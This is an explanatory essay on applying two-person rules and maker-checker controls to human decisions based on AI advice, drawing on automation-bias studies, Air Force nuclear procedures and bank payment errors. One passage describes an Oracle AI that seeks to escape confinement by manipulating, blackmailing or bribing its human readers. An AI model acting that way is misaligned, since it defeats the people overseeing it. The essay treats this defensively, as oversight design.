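# Two-Person Rules and Separation of Duties for Acting on AI Output

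## What two-person rules are and why they are proposed for AI advice

A two-person rule allows an action only if at least two authorised people take part in it. Armed forces use such rules for nuclear weapons, and banks use them for large payments, where they are usually called dual control. In both cases, the rule is meant to stop a traitor, or someone whose judgement lapses, from causing harm alone.

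Some people now suggest the same arrangement for acting on advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can only produce output for humans to read, such as a suggested diagnosis or a recommended setting for a machine. Researchers call the pure form an Oracle AI, which *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 article, defines as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Many AI systems now run software and operate equipment themselves. An advice-only system's output, though, affects the world only if a human reader acts on it, so the reader's judgement is the last safeguard.

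### Why one reader is a weak barrier

A reviewer is a person whose approval an organisation requires before anyone acts on AI output, and usually there is only one. An article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology describes regulators as turning "instinctively" to human review, on the reasoning that if the machine errs, a person will be there to step in and take responsibility.

The main problem with the remedy is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to report, instead of checking other available information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. An approval rule applies only to errors of commission.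 If the AI should have recommended a change and did not, there is nothing to approve, however many reviewers the organisation has.

The habit of following AI advice is hard to break partly because following it is often sensible. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave studied people who could consult a chatbot while solving reasoning problems, and they call the uncritical adoption of its answers "cognitive surrender". According to PsyPost, people got about 46% of the answers right when working alone, 71% when the chatbot's advice was correct, and roughly 31% when it was faulty.

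Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. On those twelve, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary clinics, because the AI was simulated and a real product that made so many errors would not stay in use for long.

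A reviewer might learn over time which adviser to distrust, but that seems to require somebody to reveal the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people hard two-option questions on physics, probability and similar subjects, then let them discuss a few with a chatbot instructed to defend a particular answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a chatbot that had always been right 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. When they saw no answers, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for the one that had always been right. Participants had scored at about chance on these questions beforehand, so they had little knowledge with which to resist, and a specialist would have more. The results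 without feedback are the more worrying ones because much high-stakes advice is given under similar conditions. A poor engineering decision may take years to become apparent, and by then nobody connects it with one recommendation.

A reviewer also needs to be willing to hold back when unsure, and AI advice can weaken that willingness. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about tiny visual details in films, using questions that the AI would almost always get wrong. Participants could decline any question. In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined 44% of the time and people who could ask the AI declined 3% of the time. In another, access to the AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100 and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. Paying people for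 right answers and fining them for wrong ones made them consult the AI somewhat less, but they still declined far less often than people who had no AI. Film trivia is an extreme case because participants had nothing to check the advice against, whereas a reviewer at work usually does, if there is time to look.

Other evidence is more favorable to a single reviewer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with cadets at the military academy at West Point and found automation bias, measured as following incorrect advice, in 9.0% of cases for the public and 3.9% for the cadets. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases, and nearly nine in ten of those overrides were correct. These figures don't show how many of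 the tool's errors were among the 98% of cases the radiologists let stand, which is the number that matters for a safety rule.

Outside the laboratory, the organisation around the reviewer can weaken the check further. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives examples. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that scores the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The tool may simply have been good, and the figure alone can't settle that. In a clearer case from Poland, employment advisers had the formal power to change how an algorithm classified job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. The paper borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that are in effect automated because a person signs whatever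 the system proposes.

### The case for requiring several readers

The EDPS paper recommends what it calls the four-eyes principle, under which a second person reviews or validates a critical decision that one operator has made. The recommendation is meant for operators whose attention declines because the systems they monitor rarely fail in an obvious way. According to the paper, a second person can catch occasional mistakes, reduce the effect of individual biases and make the decision easier to account for.

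The case for a two-person rule is stronger for AI that only gives advice than for automation in general. Such a system can cause harm only through a human decision, so a check on that decision works whatever is wrong with the model, and nobody has to understand the model's internals. A hospital or a utility can adopt the rule without the developer's help and use it only for the few actions that would be hard to undo. Even a reviewer who is right most of the time will let some bad advice through, and a second reviewer gives another chance to catch it.

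Two-person rules also make it easier to act on doubts about a system's advice. According to the EDPS, operators sometimes hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Under a rule that requires two signatures, a doubter can decline to sign instead of overruling the system, and whoever wants to go ahead has to persuade them.

Another argument for two-person rules is that an AI system might mislead people on purpose. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers a very capable Oracle that wants to escape its confinement and might get a human to help through means such as social manipulation, blackmail and bribery. Spies and criminals commonly use these methods to turn insiders. If two people must agree before acting, the AI has to win over both of them, and the second may never have talked to it.

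Whether two reviewers deliver all this in practice is an empirical question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists greater human accountability among the remedies that researchers have proposed for automation bias, mostly for older kinds of automation. It warns that how well such measures work depends heavily on the task and the setting.

### Related arrangements

Two other terms, separation of duties and maker-checker, often appear alongside the two-person rule, and people use them loosely. Separation of duties means splitting a process into steps held by different people, so that no one can complete it alone. For example, the clerk who adds a new supplier to the accounts does not also pay suppliers. Maker-checker, also called the four-eyes principle, is a form of separation of duties in which one person prepares a transaction and another must approve it. Banks rely on it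 heavily.

A proposed two-person rule for AI advice means two people in addition to the AI. An organisation could apply maker-checker by treating the AI as the maker and the engineer who signs as the checker, but it would still rely on a lone human reviewer, with the weaknesses measured in the experiments above.

The second person must also understand the task well enough to spot errors. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that under *two-person control*, each person must be capable of detecting "incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task. A guard who watches an engineer turn a valve without knowing which way it should turn does not meet that standard.

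### Three dangers, and a water utility

The problems the second person is supposed to detect vary, and an invented example helps show how. Suppose a water utility has an AI system that reads measurements from the treatment works and recommends changes to chemical dosing, such as a little more chlorine or less of the chemical that makes dirt clump together. The system cannot control the pumps. Two engineers must approve each recommendation before an operator changes a setting. Of 1,000 recommendations, 20 are wrong, meaning that following them would make the water less safe.

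The engineers can wrongly approve one of the 20, or they can wrongly reject good advice, which can also do harm because the water may have needed the change. Both errors are common. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people accept inaccurate AI advice and reject accurate advice, and they do not tell the two apart well enough.

The second signature is a serious obstacle to a lone wrongdoer. An engineer who wants to poison the supply, or has taken money from someone who does, must either fool a competent colleague or recruit one.

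Suppose instead that both engineers are honest, but one of them carelessly misreads a decimal point at the end of a night shift and approves ten times the right dose. The second engineer, reading the same form with a clear head, will probably read it correctly.

In the last case, a chlorine sensor has drifted and reads too high. The AI, whose advice has been sound for weeks, recommends cutting the dose and gives a coherent reason. The first engineer checks the reading, finds that it supports the recommendation, and signs. The second engineer checks the same reading and signs too. Neither has been dishonest or careless, but both believe the false reading, so the second signature does not catch the error.

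Existing two-person schemes were developed mainly to guard against wrongdoing and careless mistakes. NIST's phrase covers both, with "unauthorized" for wrongdoing and "incorrect" for mistakes. The NIST rule on "dual authorization", reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* guide, emphasises wrongdoing more clearly. Its stated purpose is to reduce insider threats, and its suggested refinement is to rotate the people involved so that they do not collude. Rotation does not help with the drifted sensor, because a new engineer would see the same number on the same screen, and the procedure that follows would be correct and fully authorised.

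Bad AI advice often resembles a faulty sensor that several people rely on, because every reviewer receives the same recommendation with the same supporting reasons. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *AI guardrails for human use*, people tend to anchor on an AI's recommendation and then look for information that confirms or contradicts it. Two engineers who anchor on the same recommendation are likely to look in the same places. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that the number of checks provides little assurance by itself, because checks that share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption may fail together.

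In the British Post Office scandal, a faulty accounting system that did not use AI reported shortfalls that did not exist, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. Kahn and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that the system was infallible, which people held on to despite substantial evidence against it. Prosecuting someone for theft takes many people, but the Post Office lacked people who doubted the accounts.

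Not all bad AI advice is of this sort. If the system recommended a dose that any chemist would recognize as wrong and one tired engineer approved it, that would be an ordinary careless mistake, and a second signature is a good remedy for those. The value of the rule at the water utility therefore depends on how many of the 20 wrong recommendations would get past only an inattentive engineer and how many would get past nearly any engineer looking at that screen, which the utility can't know in advance.

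## Nuclear two-person control: what the second person checks

The US Air Force calls its version of the two-person rule the Two-Person Concept. It covers work on nuclear weapons, the systems that deliver them, and parts the Air Force has designated as critical. The Air Force publishes the rule, including what it expects the second person to notice.

Until 2020, the U.S. Air Force set out the rule in a short, separate instruction, *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013). It then replaced that instruction and moved the rule into chapter 5 of a longer one, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which it amended in 2022. Chapter 5 was still in force in February 2026, when *Nuclear Surety Standards* (2026), the local rules of Spangdahlem, a US air base in Germany, made safety staff responsible for compliance with it.

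The stated aim changed in the move. In 2013 the Air Force aimed to ensure that a lone person "cannot" perform an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure on a weapon. The newer aim is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such acts. This is weaker but probably more realistic, since two people in a room do not watch each other every second.

### How the Two-Person Concept works

The rule applies inside "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. The Air Force marks these zones at their inner entrances and forbids signs on the outside, presumably because those would show an intruder where to go. A guard who controls the entrance does not count as the second person for someone working inside.

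A commander must authorise each member of a team. A supervisor must verify that the member has passed reliability screening, knows the requirements of the task, can "promptly detect" an incorrect act, has completed the training and holds a designation for that job. The training ends with a closed-book test of at least 20 questions with a pass mark of 80%, and staff repeat the training every 15 months. Anyone who fails must retrain and pass a different test before doing nuclear work. Two people who hold only interim certification may not form a team.

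The Air Force bars anyone with Sigma 14 access from teams that can reach a weapon because of what they know. Sigma 14 is an Energy Department category for information on how someone could detonate a weapon without authority. Such a person might be very good at noticing a colleague's tampering, but the Air Force evidently worries more about what that person could do with the knowledge.

The screening programme exists because a two-person rule fails if both people are unreliable. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), an official interviews each candidate and looks for warning signs such as dishonesty, serious debt, criminal conduct or a mental disorder that affects reliability. Members agree to let officials review their medical, police, employment and credit records, and military members take a drug test every year. Members must report anything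 that could affect their own or a colleague's reliability, and failing to do so can count against them. If a doctor prescribes a drug that might impair a member's judgement, medical staff must tell the official immediately, and the official can suspend the member from nuclear duty. The Air Force does not treat removal from the programme as a punishment, which should make people more willing to report a colleague.

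A team member who notices a wrong procedure or an unauthorised act must also take "immediate, positive steps" to prevent or stop it and must report it to a supervisor.

A violation of the two-person rule occurs when a lone person in a no-lone zone has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon or damage it, even if they did neither. By the same logic, if a team has more than two members, one of them can use a lavatory inside the zone, out of everyone's sight, provided that the lavatory gives no access to the weapon.

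The Air Force permits some departures from the rule, such as those allowed by a weapon's own safety rules or made in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon's security. A war exercise does not count as an emergency. During maintenance at a launch control centre, one qualified person may watch the door alone, but only after workers have removed every critical component and secured the entrance with two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations.

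Aircraft may be an exception to two-person control. The Department of Defense's *DoD General Nuclear Weapon System Safety Rules* (1996) gave "alert fly" as an example of an operation that a specific safety rule could exempt. Today the Air Force bars pilots with only interim certification from flying a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, which implies that a fully certified pilot may fly one alone.

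### From the order to the launch

The United States keeps its Minuteman III nuclear missiles in underground silos. Two officers in a buried launch control centre several miles away control ten of them, according to *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert*, a 2015 fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns to reduce nuclear risks.

For much of a shift, the officers do not have to watch each other. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) allow one of them to sleep on duty. Both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorised act when the danger is greater, such as when the container of authenticators is unlocked, when most kinds of visitor are in the centre, or when no other centre can monitor and block the missiles. Authenticators are the secret material for testing whether an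 order is genuine.

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how a launch would have gone at Delta One, a launch centre now part of a historic site. The two officers would have heard an alarm, then a coded message over a speaker. After verifying that the message was authentic, they would have unlocked a small red safe and taken out two launch keys, one for each officer's console. The commander would then have called out the codes one character at a time while the deputy verified and repeated each one. They would then have turned their keys at the same time. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both.

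Current rules still require both officers to authenticate an order before they begin to enable or launch a missile. The Air Force also forbids any individual, courier team or installation team to hold, at one time, a combination of codes that reveals what is needed to launch a weapon.

According to Wiese, an Air Force public affairs writer, in *The myth of the big red button*, each crew's key turn sends a single "launch vote" to the missile, and a launch takes votes from two separate crews. A crew that decided to start a war would therefore need a second vote, either from a crew in a different underground centre or from an aircraft that carries launch equipment.

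Other crews can also block a launch. At least two centres in a squadron must normally monitor each missile and be able to inhibit it, which means cancelling a launch command. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised command must start inhibiting immediately. If a missile receives only one launch command, a timer must run for at least 30 minutes to give the other centres time to notice and stop it. It seems that a single command could eventually take effect if nobody intervened, so protection against a rogue crew depends partly on the vigilance of the others.

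According to Wiese, several centres can also override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. The Air Force wants missiles never to launch without the president's order and always to launch with it. If every crew had a veto, a rogue launch would be nearly impossible, but a single reluctant or disloyal crew could also disable the missiles. The designers treated both wrong approvals and wrong rejections as serious failures.

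### Whether the order is genuine and whether it is wise

At each of these steps, the second person checks an act against something that somebody else has already approved. In maintenance, the standard is a written procedure, and the Air Force requires its staff to perform nuclear surety procedures "exactly as written". In a launch, it is the president's order. Authentication establishes that the order came from the right source, but not whether it is wise, reckless or based on a mistake.

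The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) describes the president as the "sole authority" for using US nuclear weapons. Its standards call for measures to prevent deliberate launches, except on war orders or at the direction of competent authority. Two officers must agree that an order is real, but no one has to agree with the president that it is wise.

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him. When he contested the discharge, the Air Force argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful.

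That position has some merit. Launch officers sit underground with little information about the crisis, and the Park Service says the whole procedure takes less than five minutes. An officer who paused to assess the president's state of mind would mostly be guessing. Deterrence also depends on other countries believing that the missiles will launch when the president orders it, and few people would want two missile officers to decide national policy. Even so, Hering had found a real gap. If the president were deranged, the authentication, keys and votes could all work as intended and the missiles would still launch. Screening does not close this gap and may widen it. Wiese explains that the programme removes people who might launch without an order, and also people less likely to turn their keys when ordered.

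A launch order based on an honest mistake by the president would pass the same checks. The Union of Concerned Scientists distinguishes accidental and unauthorised launches from a deliberate launch in response to a false warning of attack, in which everyone could be loyal, sane and careful. Officials can compare satellite and radar warnings before the president decides, but the launch crew receives only the order.

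The group proposes slowing down a launch rather than requiring more people to approve it. Maintenance crews would turn a safety switch in every silo, so that the president could no longer launch these missiles within minutes of a warning. The group cites an estimate that crews could put the whole force back on alert in under 12 hours. However, a real attack could destroy the missiles before the crews reached them.

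Specialists elsewhere in the Air Force examine whether the steps in a checklist are sound before two technicians open it. Units must submit technical orders that contain nuclear surety procedures at least 120 days before they want certification. If the Air Force's safety centre asks for an independent evaluation of a weapon system, the evaluators must come from an organisation with no direct responsibility for designing, producing or operating it. The technicians can detect an incorrect act quickly because someone has already defined the correct one.

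### If the engineers worked like a launch crew

Suppose the water utility from the earlier example copied the launch procedure faithfully. The AI recommends cutting the chlorine dose. The first engineer confirms that the recommendation came from the utility's own system and concerns the right treatment plant. The second reads the new dose aloud while the first enters it, and both press "approve" at separate desks.

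This procedure would stop a forged recommendation, a typing error or an engineer acting alone. It would not stop a bad recommendation based on the drifted sensor, which the two engineers would carry out accurately.

The procedure works for the missile crew because the president's order has authority. Once the officers know the order is genuine, the Air Force considers the question of what to do settled. An AI recommendation has no such authority. When the engineers confirm that it is genuine, they learn only what the AI produced, and they still have to decide whether to follow it.

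An organisation could start treating advice as an order without deciding to. For safety design, the U.S. Air Force considers targeting data that arrives through national command channels "valid upon receipt". That makes sense for a weapon system, which is not supposed to choose its own targets. At a utility, the equivalent would be an approval form with boxes for "recommendation received" and "setting entered correctly", but no space for the engineers' own reasons for thinking the change was right.

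The utility could turn part of the question of merit into a question of conformity by having its chemists set limits in advance, such as a minimum dose and a maximum change per day. The second engineer could then check each recommendation against those limits, which even a tired engineer can do reliably. The limits would catch advice that any chemist would recognise as wrong, but they would miss wrong advice that falls within the permitted range, which is what a slowly drifting sensor is likely to produce. The utility also cannot review every recommendation as thoroughly as the Air Force reviews a checklist, because an AI that gives new advice several times a day does not leave 120 days for each review.

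### What a utility could copy

Physical enforcement transfers well to software. The two locks on the door and the distance between the launch switches prevent one person from acting alone, even if both people have forgotten the rule. A utility could similarly program its control software to accept a change only after two people had approved it with their own credentials at separate terminals. Two signatures on paper are weaker, because an engineer can make the change first and collect the second signature afterwards. The utility could also borrow the Air Force's definition of a violation and investigate whenever one engineer could have changed a setting alone. A shared password would then be a violation even if nobody had misused it.

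The requirement that each team member be competent could also apply to reviewing AI output, although the test would have to change. Knowing the procedure helps a technician spot a departure from it, but an engineer reviewing AI advice has to recognise a bad recommendation that comes with a plausible explanation. The ban on pairing two people with interim certification could apply unchanged, since the mammogram experiment suggests that two newcomers would be a poor check on an AI.

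Screening would help a utility less. The utility could reasonably relieve an engineer temporarily, without penalty, for exhaustion or strong medication, and it might run background checks on the few people who can approve dangerous changes. Few civilian employers could justify reading their staff's medical and credit records. Screening would also help only in cases of wrongdoing or impairment. A utility should not copy the preference for people who will turn the key when told to, because it needs reviewers who will sometimes refuse.

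The utility could easily adopt the duty to stop a colleague, but it would have to define an incorrect act. In a no-lone zone, touching the wrong switch is clearly incorrect. At the utility, the dangerous act is more likely to be an approval by someone who has not looked at the data, which on most forms looks the same as following the procedure. If the utility's rule listed this as a violation, the second engineer would have to challenge it as well as refuse to sign.

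The override is harder to copy safely. A missile crew that refuses to vote does not prevent a launch if other crews vote for it. If a manager at the utility could take a rejected recommendation to one pair of engineers after another until a pair signed, a refusal would have little effect. The utility still needs some way to appeal, because the engineers may have been wrong to reject the advice. A reasonable process would require whoever hears the appeal to answer the first pair's objections.

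The 30-minute timer might be the most useful part of the missile system to borrow. After two engineers approved a change, the software could delay it for a set period, during which any other qualified engineer could cancel it. This would suit planned adjustments better than emergencies, when waiting half an hour could make the water unsafe.

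## Maker-checker and separation of duties in finance

A launch crew checks its actions against an order, and the Air Force does not ask the crew whether the order is right. A bank's second reviewer has the harder job of checking a payment against a record of what somebody owes or requested, and the payment may be wrong even when an honest colleague prepared it by the normal procedure. Reviewing AI advice is closer to the bank reviewer's job than to the launch crew's.

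### How separate duties turn theft into conspiracy

Accountants usually split a payment into four duties. One person initiates it, for example by entering a supplier's invoice, and another approves it. A third has custody, meaning control of the money or the system that releases it, and a fourth keeps the records.

The duties are split because one person holding two of them could commit fraud alone. A clerk who both enters and approves invoices can invent a supplier and pay it. A cashier who also keeps the books can take cash and write an entry that hides the theft. When different people hold the duties, the clerk needs someone else to approve an invoice for goods that never came, and even then the bookkeeper may notice that the stockroom has no record of them.

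The clerk can try to recruit the approver, but that is riskier. The approver may refuse or report the offer, will probably want a share, and can testify afterwards. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties*, guidance for state agencies, says one benefit of separating duties is that a dishonest user would have to collude with at least one other. It also says a second operator "will often catch mistakes made or missed by the first".

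Under maker-checker, a fraudster needs an accomplice because of how the system allocates permissions, and this holds even if the approver is inattentive. Maker-checker can also catch mistakes, but that depends on what the approver looks at and how carefully, which permissions don't guarantee.

### The formal versions

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder stated the idea as a principle of computer security, which they called separation of privilege. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the protected information. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

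The word "deception" overstates the protection, because one lie can defeat both key-holders if they both hear it and believe it. Another principle on the same list, "least common mechanism", is closer to this problem. It holds that designers should minimise the machinery that all users depend on, partly so that a mistake in it does not harm everyone. Saltzer and Schroeder had shared software in mind, but a misunderstanding that every reviewer shares can do the same kind of damage.

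David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought bookkeeping practice into computer security in a 1987 paper. Much of the earlier work had concerned military secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about integrity, meaning that nobody can change the records improperly. Specialists held a workshop in response to the paper that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

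In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change protected records only by running approved programs that make complete, balanced changes, such as a program that credits one account whenever it debits another. The system keeps a list of which person may run which program on which records. Somebody must certify that the list separates duties properly, and whoever certifies a program may not run it. Other programs test whether the records are consistent.

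Clark and Wilson also explained that a computer can confirm that the books balance but not that the goods arrived. If one person orders the goods, another records the delivery, another records the invoice and another authorises payment, the records should match reality unless several of them conspire. This works because each person has seen a different part of the transaction, whereas two people reviewing AI advice may have seen only the advice.

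Nash and Poland showed that a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions enforced a sensible separation of duties but did not satisfy Clark and Wilson's rules. They also discussed dynamic separation of duties, in which a person's permissions depend on what they have already done. For example, anyone on a team may prepare or approve payments, but nobody may approve a payment they prepared, so the software must record who prepared each one.

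The US government's main catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, treats separation of duties and dual authorisation as two controls. The first, AC-5, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating and set system permissions to match. Security staff who administer access must not also administer audits, since they could give themselves a permission, use it and remove the evidence. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* also includes advice to consider all of an organisation's systems together, because a violation can span several. For example, a clerk who is only a maker in the payments system may be able to change a supplier's bank details in another.

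Rotating approvers, as NIST advises under its dual-authorisation control, AC-3(2), makes collusion harder to plan. A dishonest clerk who cannot tell who will approve next week's transfers gains much less from corrupting one approver. A new approver may also question a habit that the previous pair had stopped noticing, though only if the newcomer learned the job differently. According to G5 Cybersecurity's copy of the control, NIST also tells organisations to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals where the public needs an immediate response.

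### One payment, step by step

A hypothetical payment shows what the maker, checker and approver each see. A furniture company instructs its bank to pay $48,000 to a timber supplier.

The maker copies the supplier's name, account number, amount and date from the company's instruction into an empty form in the bank's payment system.

The checker should compare the completed form with the original instruction, field by field. A checker who looks only at the form can notice that an account number has too few digits, but not that it belongs to the wrong supplier. Some firms use a simple blind check, in which the checker types the amount again without seeing the first entry.

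The approver is usually more senior and sees only the client, the total, the purpose and the fact that two colleagues have dealt with the payment. The approver can compare the payment with the client's balance, the bank's limits and their own knowledge of the client. If this company has never paid more than $10,000 for timber, the approver may ask why this payment is larger. Approvers rarely reopen the original instruction, so they rely on the checker for the account number.

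After the bank sends the money, someone reconciles the accounts by comparing the payments the bank expected to make with the money that moved. Reconciliation comes too late to prevent a mistake, but it uses a record that the maker did not write.

### Three approvals of the Revlon payment

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them to the lenders. In August 2020 it sent the lenders about $902 million when it meant to send about $7.8 million. *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, describes what went wrong.

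Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share in a new one, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far. Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no easy way to pay interest alone in this situation. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and divert the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" to keep the money inside the bank.

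Flexcube sent payments out by wire unless someone overrode it. According to Citibank's manual, staff had to set the FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL fields to the wash account to keep the principal from going out. The maker, who worked for the Indian contractor Wipro, set only PRINCIPAL. The checker, a team manager at Wipro, and the approver, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, both believed that this was enough. All three people carried out their steps in what Citibank called "six-eye" approval.

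The maker told the checker by email that the principal was going to the wash account, and the checker told the approver the same thing. Both reviewers were therefore given the conclusion they were supposed to verify. The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

As the checker released the payment, the software warned him that funds would leave the bank but did not show the amount. He expected the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "yes" to continue. An hour later the maker sent him screenshots showing $894 million under "Amount Paid". The maker also saw nothing wrong, because he assumed that the figure meant a payment into the wash account.

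All three people knew what Citibank wanted to do, and their emails described it correctly, but they thought they had to set only one field in the software when they had to set three. The checker and approver shared the maker's misunderstanding, so the entry looked correct to them. They could have caught a mistyped account number, but they were unlikely to catch this error without going back to the manual. A fourth reviewer trained in the same team would probably have approved the payment too.

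Flexcube's design made the mistake easier. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned that people make errors when they must translate what they want into a very different language, and had recommended that a system default to the safer outcome. In Flexcube, staff had to fill in three account fields to keep the money in the bank, and an incomplete instruction sent it out.

The checker himself found the error at about nine the next morning, during a routine check for "cash breaks", differences between the previous day's credits and debits. He quickly saw amounts equal to the outstanding principal. He was no more expert than the evening before, but he was now looking at a record of where the money had gone, which did not depend on anyone's understanding of the fields.

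Even then, the false belief lasted several hours. The approver suggested a "tech issue" and warned colleagues that Flexcube was "not working properly". He did not tell colleagues until early afternoon that the team had made a processing error. An organisation investigating a bad AI-assisted decision could similarly blame the system for the reviewers' error, or the reviewers for a system fault, if its investigators share the reviewers' assumptions.

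### The lenders who did not ask

Citibank asked the lenders for its money back that afternoon. Some returned about $385 million, but ten investment managers, acting for lenders who had received about $500 million, refused. In 2021 the trial court let them keep the money under a New York rule that a creditor may keep a mistaken payment of a genuine debt if the creditor had no notice of the mistake.

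The appeals court overturned that judgment in September 2022. One reason was that the loan was not due for another three years, so the lenders were not yet entitled to the principal. The other was that they were on "inquiry notice", meaning they knew facts that would make a prudent person ask questions, so the law treated them as knowing what the answers would have revealed. The lenders had reason to ask because they had not received the advance notice of early repayment that their contract required, Revlon appeared to be insolvent, and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value.

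Four of the ten managers had learned of the principal payment before Citibank's request reached them. One, Symphony, checked whether its other clients had also been paid. The check confirmed that the money had arrived but could not show whether Citibank had meant to send it. None of the ten called Citibank or Revlon to ask.

The judges noticed that the lenders had nothing to gain by asking, because the truth could only cost them money. The court therefore had to imagine how a prudent person would behave if ignorance carried a risk of loss. Employers face a similar problem with reviewers. If asking a question delays the work and a wrong approval has no consequences for the reviewer, the reviewer has little reason to ask, whatever the law might expect of a prudent person.

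Citibank settled with all ten lenders in December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

### The $81 trillion credit

Citibank's parent company, Citigroup, made a much larger error in April 2024 but lost no money. According to *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, the $280 was meant for a customer's escrow account in Brazil.

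In March, a filter for possible sanctions violations blocked four transactions totaling $280. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in the system. Its technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen was prefilled with 15 zeros that the user had to delete, and the employee did not. A second official, assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next morning, also missed the error.

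The Revlon reviewers needed to know an obscure rule to catch the mistake. Here, anyone who read the amount would have known it was wrong, because it was nearly three times the annual output of the US economy. The reason the second official missed the error is not public. They may have skipped the amount or read the figure they expected to find. Either way, this was an ordinary lapse of the kind that a second signature should catch.

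A third employee found the error 90 minutes after the bank had posted the payment. Fortune (2025) and the Financial Times both report that the employee detected a problem with the bank's account balances. The employee traced this problem to the entry responsible rather than checking the payment form, and could have done so without knowing that the intended payment was $280. Citigroup credited its "detective controls", so an automated report may have drawn the employee's attention to the balances.

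This error was easy to find by looking at balances, since $81 trillion is far more than any bank holds. An extra $81,000 in a large account could go unnoticed for much longer. Citigroup also recorded ten near misses of at least $1 billion that year and 13 the year before, in which it processed a wrong amount but was able to recover the money. Former regulators and bank risk managers told the Financial Times that near misses above $1 billion were unusual among US banks.

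In both cases, people who reviewed the payment missed the error, and someone who looked at the resulting accounts found it. Citigroup staff reversed the $81 trillion entry within hours because the money had moved only between two of the bank's own ledger accounts. Getting back the disputed part of the Revlon money took more than two years because it had gone to outside lenders, 315 in all.

Saltzer and Schroeder described the general trade-off under the name "compromise recording". A thief can break into a flimsy filing cabinet even if its padlock is unbreakable, but the owner will see the damage and know about the theft. That is enough if the owner can still do something about it. The same applies to AI advice at the water utility. An engineer could sample the water after a small change in dose and reverse the change if the result looked wrong, but a dose large enough to poison people needs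 to be checked before the pumps respond.

### The call-back rule

Many frauds begin with an instruction that looks genuine. A finance clerk receives an email, apparently from a supplier giving new bank details or a director asking for an urgent transfer. Under the call-back rule, the clerk must confirm the instruction with the supposed sender before paying, using contact details from a separate source, such as the signed contract or the company directory.

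The contact details used to confirm a request need to come from a separate source, because a criminal who wrote the email will also answer a reply to it and will have put their own telephone number in the signature. A clerk who calls that number will hear a friendly voice confirm everything, and will then have two confirmations from the same criminal.

The call-back rule also needs separation of duties. A clerk who can both make payments and edit the directory can replace the director's number with a friend's and still follow the rule.

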